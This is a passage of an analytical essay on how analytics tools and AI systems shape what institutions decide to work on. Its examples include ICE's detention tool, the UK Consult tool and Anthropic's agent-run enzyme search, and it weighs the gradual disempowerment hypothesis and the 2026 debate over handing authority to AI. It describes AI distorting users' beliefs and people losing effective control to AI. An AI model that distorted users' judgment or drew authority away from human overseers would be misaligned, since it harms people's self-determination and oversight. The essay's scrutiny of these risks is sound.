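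Officers still had to ask each new detainee dozens of questions, which could take 30 minutes or more, according to the 2018 complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. But no set of answers could now produce a recommendation to release. Feldman and March would probably have seen this as gathering information for appearances.

### What the new recommendations did

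The recommendations still affected whether people were released. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared ICE's decisions before and after June 5 and found that releases, including those on bond, fell abruptly from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The president had signed his order months earlier, so a general shift in officers' attitudes can't easily explain a sharp drop in June. But ICE may have given officers new instructions at the same time as the new software, and Hausman can't separate the effect of the changed recommendations from that of changes in the flight-risk scores.

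Before ICE removed the tool's release recommendation, officers had followed its advice as selectively as any judge, overriding well over half of its recommendations to release people and almost none of its recommendations to detain them. Releases still fell by half after the removal, which suggests that the release recommendation had influenced decisions. Perhaps some officers would release a person only if the tool supported them. Supervisors more often overruled those who continued to release people against its advice.

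This result shows how both accounts of risk scores can be true. ICE's leaders used the tool for an aim they already had, as the rival account holds. The tool also affected what the officers below them did, but their decisions can't show whether it changed what they thought detention was for.

How much a score changes decisions probably depends heavily on how independent the officials using it are. ICE officers answer to supervisors who review their decisions. Judges can depart from a score more freely, and Hausman cites a study in which they rejected 57% of recommendations to divert offenders from prison and 27% of recommendations against it. Judges may also lose interest in a tool. Esthappan describes research in Kentucky, where judges' use of risk scores rose sharply, then fell equally sharply when official support for the tool waned. An agency that wants a score to have a lasting effect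 on decisions may therefore need to keep supervising the people who use it.

### Policy inside the software

Green and Chen worry about unintended changes in priorities. At ICE, senior officials intended the change, but most of the people it affected had no way to see it. ICE had removed the release recommendation about a year before Reuters reported it in June 2018. Evans and Koulish found that ICE did not show the tool's results to detained immigrants, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed their detention.

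In ICE's defense, the president had announced his policy in a public order, and elected governments are entitled to set enforcement priorities. An ICE spokesman noted that staff could still override the tool. But the order set out a general policy that people could oppose, while the tool was presented as assessing whether a particular person was likely to flee or cause harm. An immigrant the tool classifies as a risk has to prove that he isn't one, and he can't do that properly without knowing that the government has changed the definition of risk.

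## What changes when the tool proposes the questions?

ICE's detention tool could use only the factors, cutoffs and recommendations that officials had built into it. Tools built on language models, which produce text in response to general instructions, can also identify problems that nobody specified in advance. People who use these tools may choose fewer of their own questions, or they may consider more questions than they would have thought of alone.

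A tool can take a larger part in setting an agenda in four steps:

| What the tool does | Example | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Displays chosen metrics | A ranking of baseball clubs by runs gained from challenges | The metrics, and everything that follows |
| Suggests what to look at next | An assistant that proposes questions about a sales chart | Whether to follow the suggestion |
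| Selects or summarizes what people see | A UK government tool that sorts public comments into themes | What to do about the themes |
| Acts on a problem it has picked | AI agents that set their own tasks in a search for enzymes | The overall goal, and what to do with the results |

One product can combine several of these steps. People don't necessarily lose influence with each step, since a manager who ignores every suggestion has as much control as one who has only a chart.

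### Suggested questions

Many business dashboards now include an assistant that proposes follow-up questions. If sales fell by 4% last month, it might offer to show which region or product accounted for the drop.

An assistant that draws only on sales records can suggest comparing regions, but it can't suggest asking why some people never became customers. A similarly limited assistant would have given the city agency many suggestions about projects A and B and none about project C. A general language model doesn't have this limit, because it can suggest collecting data that the organization lacks. If the agency's staff asked it how to choose between A and B, it might suggest looking for other projects first. That would depend partly on how the vendor set it up and how the staff worded the request.

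People often ignored earlier tools' suggestions. The online retailers looked at their dashboard's recommendations less than at any other report, and many police officers in Los Angeles thought they didn't need a map to know where the crime was. But a suggestion can affect even someone who doesn't want to follow it. Once the assistant has proposed comparing regions, a manager who doesn't compare them may have to explain why to her boss.

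### Sorting public comments

The UK government runs about 500 public consultations a year, asking people to comment on its plans. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government page about an AI tool called Consult, estimates that processing the replies costs £20 million a year.

*Consult*, a record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains that the tool generates a list of topics for each question and then matches the replies to them. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the topics might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Officials then explore the results on a dashboard.

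*Government-Built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (Horton, 2025) reports that officials used Consult on more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry, and that it grouped thousands of written comments into themes in about two hours. The review informed the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the regulator of water companies in England and Wales, but that doesn't show that Consult's themes affected the decision.

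The government tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. In matching replies to themes, the tool scored 0.76 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of its matches that are right) with recall (the share of the right matches that it finds). If precision and recall were equal, about a quarter of the tool's matches would be wrong, and it would miss about a quarter of the right ones. Reviewers made no changes for 60% of replies, and their corrections hardly affected which themes were most common.

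These results are reassuring about how well the tool sorts replies, but they are weaker evidence about its choice of themes. Suppose 1,000 people comment on the plan for food advertising. Of these, 220 want cheaper vegetables, 180 want higher taxes on junk food, 300 write about freedom of choice, and the rest raise smaller points. If the tool puts the first two groups into one theme about prices, that theme ranks first with 400 replies. If it gives each proposal its own theme, freedom of choice ranks first with 300. The tool could sort every reply correctly either way, so an accuracy score wouldn't show that the choice of themes had changed the government's summary of public opinion. TechRadar's *Humphrey to the rescue*, named after the set of government tools that includes Consult, also points out that choosing themes is subjective, which makes the tool's accuracy hard to judge.

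The UK government said in a 2025 press release that officials would always review the themes and how Consult had sorted the replies. Officials will probably find it easier to notice a misplaced reply than a missing theme. The child welfare workers in Colorado discussed each family before they opened the risk score, whereas an official who starts from Consult's themes hasn't yet formed her own view.

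Human analysts also have to choose themes, however, and no minister would have read 50,000 comments. Officials can filter and search the replies on Consult's dashboard, so they could check what a small group, such as patients injured by a procedure, had written. Like the accountant who could redo a plan in 15 minutes, they may ask questions that used to take too long to answer. The larger risk may come from using one tool for hundreds of consultations. Two analysts would group comments differently, but if Consult tends to miss a certain kind of objection, it may miss it in every department.

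### A search for enzymes

Consult works on a question that officials have already put to the public. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced a search in which the models had chosen much of the work themselves. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the models found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists." CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

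*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which scientists gave Claude one brief: to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. Copies of the model, called agents, then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

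During a side investigation, one agent was reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it noticed a pattern of repeats. Before writing up the find, it counted the repeats and checked whether earlier papers or known systems contained anything similar. Scientists in Anthropic's lab then found that the repeats are copied into a set of short RNA molecules, but nobody knows what the system does.

People set the goal here, and the agents chose how to pursue it. By filing only 19 reports, the agents also decided what the scientists would look at. If one of the unreported candidates was more important, the scientists may never find out.

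Some biologists thought Anthropic overstated the importance of the result. One wrote that noticing an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. If so, the search reversed the usual division of labor between people and analytics tools, because the agents came up with a question that human scientists now have to answer.

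### Who guided the search?

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. He wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations with the model, which the company denies.

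The argument continued into October, when CNN covered it in Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) gives details from CNN's interviews. Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished research. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not demonstrate that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on much more human direction and existing knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies.

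Who found the pattern first is a separate question from who chose to look for it. Mestre may have found it first even if the agents later found it without help. If he is mistaken about his own work, Anthropic's scientists might still have steered the agents closely. Outsiders can't compare the two findings until his research is published, and the comparison wouldn't show who guided the search.

Anthropic says people wrote the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work, while the agents judged which candidates looked interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the scientific paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He said such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the change was real, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and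 used its own judgment about what mattered in the data.

The two scientists may be looking at different parts of the same project. People chose the type of enzyme and the database, which ruled out nearly every other question in biology before the agents started. Within those limits, an agent chose to follow up on the repeats.

Even that choice may owe a lot to people. According to Anthropic's announcement, a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments, so its scientists could have influenced what the model treats as interesting months before they wrote the brief. The announcement also notes that scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. The biology papers in the model's training data probably repeat that story many times. A complete log of the 21.5 hours would show which agent opened which task, but not why a row of repeats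 seemed worth pursuing.

Further searches would provide better evidence. Anthropic could give the same brief to a model that its biologists had not trained, or ask its own model for anything unusual in the database without naming an enzyme. If the agents still found the same system, the team's guidance would look less important. It would also help to know whether the lab had run other searches that found nothing.

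An organization would have the same difficulty with much less at stake. If a manager picks one of three questions that an assistant proposed, the minutes of the meeting will show that she chose it, but not what she would have asked without the assistant or why it proposed those three.

### AI in 41 million papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether AI changes what scientists study across six natural sciences, a question that a single search can't answer. The latest version covers 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025. It leaves out computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods as well as use them.

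To find the papers that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model that can classify text, on titles and abstracts. They first gave it papers from eight AI journals and conferences as positive examples and a random selection of other papers as negative ones. They then used the model to identify more publications that specialize in AI, and trained it again on those. The retrained model labeled 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI. Twelve experts checked a sample of 1,320 papers, with three experts judging each one. The model had an F1 score of 0.875 against their judgments.

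The most common methods the study found include support vector machines, which sort cases into categories, and principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. Most of these tools analyzed data chosen by scientists and could not propose questions. A scientist who asked a chatbot for ideas but didn't mention it would count as not using AI. The study is therefore mainly evidence about conventional analytics tools. Its results for the years since 2023, when language models spread, are similar but preliminary.

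The table shows the main comparisons. In the rows marked with an asterisk, the figure for work without AI is set to 1.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year* | 3.02 | 1 |
| Citations per scientist per year* | 4.84 | 1 |
| Years before a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 | 8.70 |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Range of topics* | 0.95 | 1 |
| Citations between papers that build on the same work* | 0.78 | 1 |

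AI may not have caused all of the difference in output. A scientist counts as an AI user once she has published a paper that uses AI, and someone who publishes more has more chances to do so. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as a user, compared with 2% for a scientist with three. Prolific scientists would be more common among AI users even if AI had no effect on output. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

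### Did AI narrow science?

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model, SPECTER 2.0, to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Papers on similar subjects lie close together in this space. From each field they drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't. For each group they found the average position, c, and then the distance from there to the farthest paper:

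KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper, and KE is "knowledge extent". The measurement was repeated 1,000 times, and the median extent was 4.63% smaller for the papers that used AI. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The 4.63% figure compares distances, not numbers of topics, so it doesn't mean that AI led scientists to abandon that share of their subjects. A single unusual paper also determines the extent of each sample. By a second measure, how evenly papers are spread across a field, work using AI was also more concentrated.

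A more serious limitation is that the study compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, rather than comparing science with AI to science without it. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one can't make the whole narrower. Science would narrow only if scientists gave up other topics to work on those suited to AI. The comparison therefore supports the claim that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics, but not Hao and colleagues' stronger claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied.

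Other shared methods might produce the same result. Papers that rely on electron microscopes probably cover fewer subjects than papers in general, because the microscopes are useless for many questions. Papers that use AI also share terms such as "neural network", which may lead a model to place them closer together than their subjects warrant. Comparing AI with another widely used method would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

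Hao and colleagues tested several explanations for why scientists use AI on some topics more than others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders made almost no difference. Data availability appeared to be a major factor, as the streetlight effect would predict. But scientists in a data-rich field may take up AI because they need help with the data, without changing their subject. Researchers could help show whether scientists change subjects by following the same people before and after they first use AI, much as the study of genes and diseases followed individual diseases.

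The citations can also be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose ten papers cite the same earlier work. They could contain up to 45 citations to one another. If they contain nine, the rate is 20%. For papers that build on work using AI, the rate was 22% lower, which in this example would mean about seven citations instead of nine. Hao and colleagues call such papers "lonely crowds" and think scientists are gathering around popular problems without building on each other's results.

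A useful tool could produce the same pattern. Biologists studying malaria and biologists studying plants might both cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and have no reason to cite each other. This would also help explain why papers that cite work using AI covered 3.46% more ground, on average, than papers that cite other work. If AI mostly led scientists to the same few problems, one might expect these papers to cover less.

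Hao and colleagues also found signs of duplicated effort. They compared pairs of papers that cited the same earlier work. The closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 76.5% closer together than the closest pairs that did. But the sample had about ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, and the closest pair in a larger group will usually be closer. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

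### When many users ask the same assistant

The study raises the possibility, relevant outside science too, that a tool could help each user and still narrow what a whole group explores. Language models could plausibly have this effect, because thousands of organizations can ask the same model for advice.

Suppose there are 100 ideas that a small retailer might try, and 20 retailers each think of five at random. Together they would think of about 64 different ideas on average. Now suppose they all ask the same assistant instead, and it gives each of them eight ideas from the same list of 12. Each retailer considers more ideas than before and could truthfully say that the assistant broadened its thinking, but the group as a whole now considers at most 12.

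The result depends on whether the assistant's ideas replace the retailers' own. If each retailer keeps its original five and adds the assistant's eight, the group's range of ideas can't fall. The retailers might still all choose the same idea, the one the assistant recommends most strongly. An experiment would therefore need to measure both how many ideas each person considers and what they finally choose, because people can consider more ideas while their choices become more alike.

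If the assistant's 12 ideas are like the diamond in the gem experiment, most retailers will gain by making similar choices. If they are more like the ruby, perhaps nobody will find out what the other 88 ideas are worth. Retailers in the same town also compete, so an idea that would help one of them may be worth little once they have all adopted it.

How similar the advice is will depend on what users tell the model. Twenty retailers who type the same short question will probably get similar answers, while those who describe their customers, costs and past failures are more likely to get different ones. A user can also ask for 50 ideas, or for objections to her own. The same model could therefore widen the range of questions a manager asks if she uses it to challenge her plans, or narrow it if she accepts the first answer.

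### Evidence from organizations

The strongest evidence from real organizations, such as the studies of online retailers and police arrests, is about tools that take only the first step. Researchers have measured other effects, such as the extra weight people give to numbers, mainly in the laboratory. For the third step, the UK government has measured how quickly and accurately Consult sorts comments, but those measurements don't show what officials do with the comments. The enzyme search, an example of the fourth step, took place in a company, but it is a single case and its history is disputed.

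Results from science may not carry over to companies and governments. Many scientists can choose their own topics, and they benefit from papers and citations, so a tool that speeds up publication gives them a reason to move to topics where the tool works well. An employee usually works on what her manager assigns, so AI may have little effect on which problems she works on. But if the manager also uses AI to decide what to assign, it could redirect a whole department at once.

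Consult would be a good way to study this inside a government. Officials could draw up two reasonable lists of themes from the same comments, one that combines the proposals about food prices and one that separates them, then randomly give one list to each person who writes advice for ministers. If the two groups recommended different policies, the choice of themes would have changed the advice, even with every comment sorted correctly.

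## Does this amount to a gradual loss of human agenda-setting?

An official who distrusts Consult's themes can still read the comments herself, and a laboratory can stop running AI searches, so a loss of influence over one agenda need not be permanent. The more serious worry is that thousands of decisions to rely on AI tools, each sensible for whoever makes it, could leave people with little say over what their institutions work on. This is one form of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over institutions as AI takes on their roles, without any sudden takeover.

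### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the hypothesis to economies, cultures and governments. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
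3. AI could replace people in most of these roles, and competition rewards the companies and governments that let it.
4. As institutions need people less, strikes, boycotts and votes lose force, and institutions drift away from what people want.
5. The drift spreads. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can use the money to lobby against limits on AI.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer influence outcomes or command resources, perhaps not even enough to survive.

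Much of the argument depends on the second premise. A government that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and grant rights, even if its leaders care little about either. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. They think a government would have less reason to listen to voters if taxes on AI profits came to fund most of its budget.

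Kulveit and colleagues also explain why earlier machines didn't have this effect. Those machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work, which AI may also be able to do. Nobody has to plan the result, because each company or ministry may be following its own incentives. They believe people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

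### Formal authority and effective influence

Analytics tools are better evidence on whether people may keep the formal right to decide while losing influence over what comes up for decision than on whether people will lose control of the economy, which the tools can't show. Kulveit and colleagues describe a political version of the first possibility, in which politicians still formally make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is.

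Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same distinction between formal authority and effective influence, by which they mean a practical ability to shape goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. A city council that chooses between three AI-drafted plans has formal authority over the result, but it has effective influence only if its members can also reject all three, ask for a different plan and find someone able to write it.

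People can lose influence this way without losing any rights or skills. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who wants to protect a forest from development. She is short of time, so she asks an AI to draft her public comment, and the draft misstates her view. She has used her right to comment and could have written the comment herself, but the officials who read it will be misinformed about what she wants.

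Delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, because people may still be able to replace the system or take the decision back. They also note that evidence of a loss doesn't show that the loss is permanent. Examples of tools that changed an agenda are therefore not enough to establish a gradual and lasting loss of human agenda-setting. The changes would also have to build up and be hard to reverse. They would be harder to stop if people didn't notice them, or if anyone who tried to stop them lost ground to competitors.

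### Do people notice?

In experiments, people often didn't notice a change in their own priorities. Chang and colleagues' participants made different choices when an attribute appeared as a number, but hardly changed what they said was important. Green and Chen's participants treated loan applicants differently after seeing risk scores but reported no change in their priorities, though their priorities may have stayed the same.

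In organizations, somebody usually did notice. Journalists argued about traffic figures for years, and baseball fans could see the strikeouts. Child welfare workers in Colorado questioned any risk score that contradicted their own judgment. But the people affected did not always know. ICE's leaders knew that they had removed the recommendation to release, while the immigrants affected by the change had no way to find out.

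More recently, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common type of severe sign appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received more approval than average. Users' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether they are keeping their own judgment.

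Some users did notice later, and a few wrote that "it wasn't me" after sending messages that the AI had drafted. Signs of distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, although the cause is uncertain and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. The study covers individuals, and the problems were most common in personal matters such as relationships, so it is only indirect evidence about institutions.

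None of these studies measured how often people notice that a problem has never reached the agenda. The city agency's staff had both projects in front of them, so they could notice that speed was counting for more, but they had nothing to remind them of project C.

### Do the changes build up?

A small drift can matter if it keeps going in one direction. If the city agency's weight on speed rose from 0.50 by 0.01 a year, the winning project would change in the eighth year, though no single year's change would look like a decision.

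Some changes did accumulate. Strikeouts rose for more than a decade as clubs refined their answer to the question of how to win. In Los Angeles, each police stop added a point to a person's score, which made further stops more likely. The journalists' objections to metrics faded over a similar period.

But other changes faded or gave way to new ones. Judges in Kentucky used risk scores heavily at first and then largely stopped. Researchers eventually found the gene behind Tangier disease despite a distracting early lead. Baseball clubs kept changing which skills they looked for.

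Most of the studies were also too short to show whether people gradually lose control of an organization's agenda. The laboratory experiments lasted minutes, and the field studies generally compared a few years before and after a tool arrived. None tracked everything an organization chose to work on, and everything it left out, for decades. The evidence shows that changes sometimes build up, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

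### Does competition spread them?

Kulveit and colleagues expect decision makers who resist AI to lose out eventually to those who don't. How long that takes depends on how large an advantage AI gives. A company that grows 2% a year faster than an equal-sized rival takes about 35 years to become twice as big, while one that grows 20% a year faster takes about four. Tools that give a small advantage therefore leave plenty of time to respond, but AI that gives a large one may not.

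Analytics tools sometimes brought an advantage. Online retailers that used their dashboard sold more, and baseball clubs won games with tactics that bored spectators. Rivals in both fields had a reason to copy them.

Yet tools also spread without helping much. Portfolio matrices stayed popular for years with no sign that they raised profits. Police departments in three cities adopted CompStat largely to look modern. Courts and child welfare agencies have no competitors. Imitation and fashion explain these cases better than competition does, and people lose less by resisting a fashion.

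Competition also rewarded some organizations for keeping human judgment. The consumer-goods firms with the highest sales combined statistics with work such as customer interviews, and most baseball clubs hired more scouts as well as more analysts. The premise that competition generally pushes organizations to replace human judgment is the one that the record of analytics tools contradicts most clearly.

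Kulveit and colleagues could reply that organizations kept scouts and interviewers because they still did something the tools couldn't. If AI learned to interview customers better than people do, a company would no longer gain by keeping human interviewers. The firms' results are evidence about the value of combining two kinds of analysis, but they don't show that people will always have to supply one of them.

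### Can people reverse them?

People with power over a tool could usually change it, and the tool itself never prevented them. Keith Law added plate discipline to Toronto's scouting form, Nick Denton took the traffic chart off Gawker's wall, and ICE changed its tool's scoring several times in four years. These changes didn't always undo the tool's effects. Denton's writers still knew that traffic mattered after the chart was gone.

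People without that power had a much harder time. An immigrant in detention couldn't change ICE's scoring, and no single baseball club could bring back contact hitting for the fans' benefit without putting itself at a disadvantage. The league could change the rules for every club, but strikeouts barely fell even when it did.

Skills may be harder to restore than settings. If an organization stops choosing its own problems for 20 years, the people who knew how may have retired. The Houston Astros cut their scouts by about two-thirds in three years, and rebuilding the department would be a useful test if the team ever tried it. There is little evidence so far on how long such a recovery takes, and none of the cases shows a permanent loss.

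### How far does the analogy go?

The changes were easiest to reverse where somebody with independent power objected. The police union in Los Angeles kept the tracking devices in patrol cars switched off, and its objection counted because the department needed its officers. The baseball league changed its rules because it needed young fans. These examples are reassuring about analytics tools, but they also illustrate the second premise, that institutions respond to the people they depend on, so a police department that patrolled with machines would not have to satisfy a union.

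Kulveit and colleagues group web analytics with the printing press and the video camera, as technologies that changed culture while culture still needed people. On their view, we can learn little from decades of using dashboards about what happens once it no longer does.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the history of dashboards refutes gradual disempowerment, but it also limits what supporters can conclude from that history. If analytics tools are too different from AI for their failures to count against the hypothesis, Gawker's traffic chart can't be strong evidence for it either. The history is useful mainly for the smaller steps, such as whether people notice that a tool has changed how they weigh their options.

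AI could also make some of these problems easier to catch. A caseworker can't see from a risk score what it leaves out, but she could ask a language model what else to consider. Studies of older tools can't establish whether the answers would cover what matters, or whether she would still think to ask after years of good advice.

### Policy myopia as the mechanism

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes how agendas could cause the larger loss. Policy myopia is the tendency to put visible crises ahead of slow, hidden risks. Sahoo imagines governments that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

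In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to hold attention make urgent stories look more important than slow problems. Governments move money and experts to the latest crisis and gradually lose the staff who could have planned ahead. They then delegate more to AI because their own deliberation looks slow and expensive. Finally, the values people built into the AI stay fixed while the public's values change, and nobody still has the expertise to revise them.

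Sahoo supports this with a mathematical model and a numerical simulation, not with observations of governments. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. With common safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, this takes 25 to 35 years.

Such results depend heavily on what a model assumes about recovery. In an invented example, a government's capacity to plan starts at 100, loses 5% of its remaining value each year and can't recover once it falls below 50. With no rebuilding, it crosses that line in year 14. If training new staff adds 2 points a year, it crosses in year 35. If training adds 3 points, capacity levels off at 60 and never crosses. This small change in one assumption determines whether the loss is delayed or prevented, so only data on how real institutions lose and rebuild expertise could show which case is realistic.

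Parts of the story resemble real events, such as police commanders using CompStat often chasing the latest cluster of crimes instead of its causes. The claim about fixed values fits less well, since ICE rewrote its tool whenever its priorities changed. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that institutions may have stopped organizing themselves around human flourishing long before AI. If so, researchers might later blame AI for a decline that had already begun.

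### Would people put up with it?

The sociological objection is that real societies resist such a loss. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual loss include plenty of feedback that worsens the problem and none that slows it. People in these scenarios see their influence disappear without organizing against it, which would be historically unusual. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the textile workers were.

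People can resist AI without understanding what it is doing. For example, the public may demand restrictions because it blames AI for layoffs that had another cause. Jedlička calls the most extreme form of this a "social singularity", the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development.

He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, while China's government tightly controls its companies. A loss of influence in one country could serve as a warning to others.

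Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of this. They expect attempts to defend human influence in one area to meet pressure from another. For example, companies made rich by AI could use their money to shape public opinion, and a government with automated police and surveillance could stop protests that earlier governments would have had to heed. A country that restrains AI may also fall behind others that don't. They allow for people to respond, and propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic processes. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because people will gain more by evading them as AI becomes more valuable.

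Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people rebel than that rebellion works. He acknowledges that the machine-breaking had mostly short-lived effects, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His objection is strongest against the claim that people would gradually lose power without resisting.

Resistance is weaker against a gradual loss of agenda-setting, because people have to see something before they can resist it. A weaver could see the power loom that threatened his job, but a patient doesn't see her complaint disappear into a broad theme on a minister's dashboard. Her best protection may be someone else who can see it, such as an official, a journalist or a union representative. This worked in several of the cases about analytics tools, but it depends on those people still having jobs close to where decisions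 are made.

### The November 2026 dispute

By late 2026, the leaders of AI companies were arguing in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Those who favor this compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

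The article linked this view to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, he favored letting AI take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

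Executives at Anthropic's rivals rejected the idea of a handover, though they didn't name Anthropic. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea." A few days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

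Amodei had already replied on November 25, the day the Axios report appeared, that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. In his view, Axios had confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He considers completing tasks this way clearly desirable in many cases, but would slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds its successors without enough human supervision.

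Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its original story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's writings, and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, still point towards a handover.

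Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should stay in charge, so their stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Some of the disagreement is about what people in the industry expect rather than what they want. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. He says those who hold this view think the outcome is inevitable, not necessarily good, and he urges people to reject it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that most companies oppose a handover without having a better plan.

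Agenda-setting complicates Amodei's distinction because it can pass to AI through ordinary tasks. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give people orders. The leader of a research group chooses what it studies, so an AI doing that job would set an agenda without governing anyone outside the laboratory. If AI systems took similar jobs in thousands of laboratories, ministries and companies, people could keep every formal power that Amodei and his rivals want to protect and still have less influence over which problems were worked on.

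### When delegation could be legitimate

People already let others set many of their agendas. Newspaper readers let editors choose which stories to cover, and most citizens have never seen the list of bills before their legislature. Sharma and colleagues regard deference as disempowering only when it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values.

An AI could also set some agendas better than people do. One police supervisor in Los Angeles valued crime forecasts because they kept people from overreacting to a few incidents. An AI that read every complaint to a city could raise a problem that affects people with no lobbyist. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests.

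The comparison with self-driving cars is only partly helpful. Accident statistics can show whether the car should drive because almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but no such statistic can show whether a council should spend its next meeting on housing or on buses. A passenger in a self-driving car also still chooses where to go, whereas an agenda-setting tool takes over that kind of choice.

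Delegating an agenda to AI would be easier to justify if people with the authority to delegate it had openly approved, as British voters could when a party promised shorter hospital waits. They would also need to be able to see what the AI had left out, add their own items and end the arrangement without great difficulty. A council that let AI draft its agenda under these conditions would still be exercising its authority.

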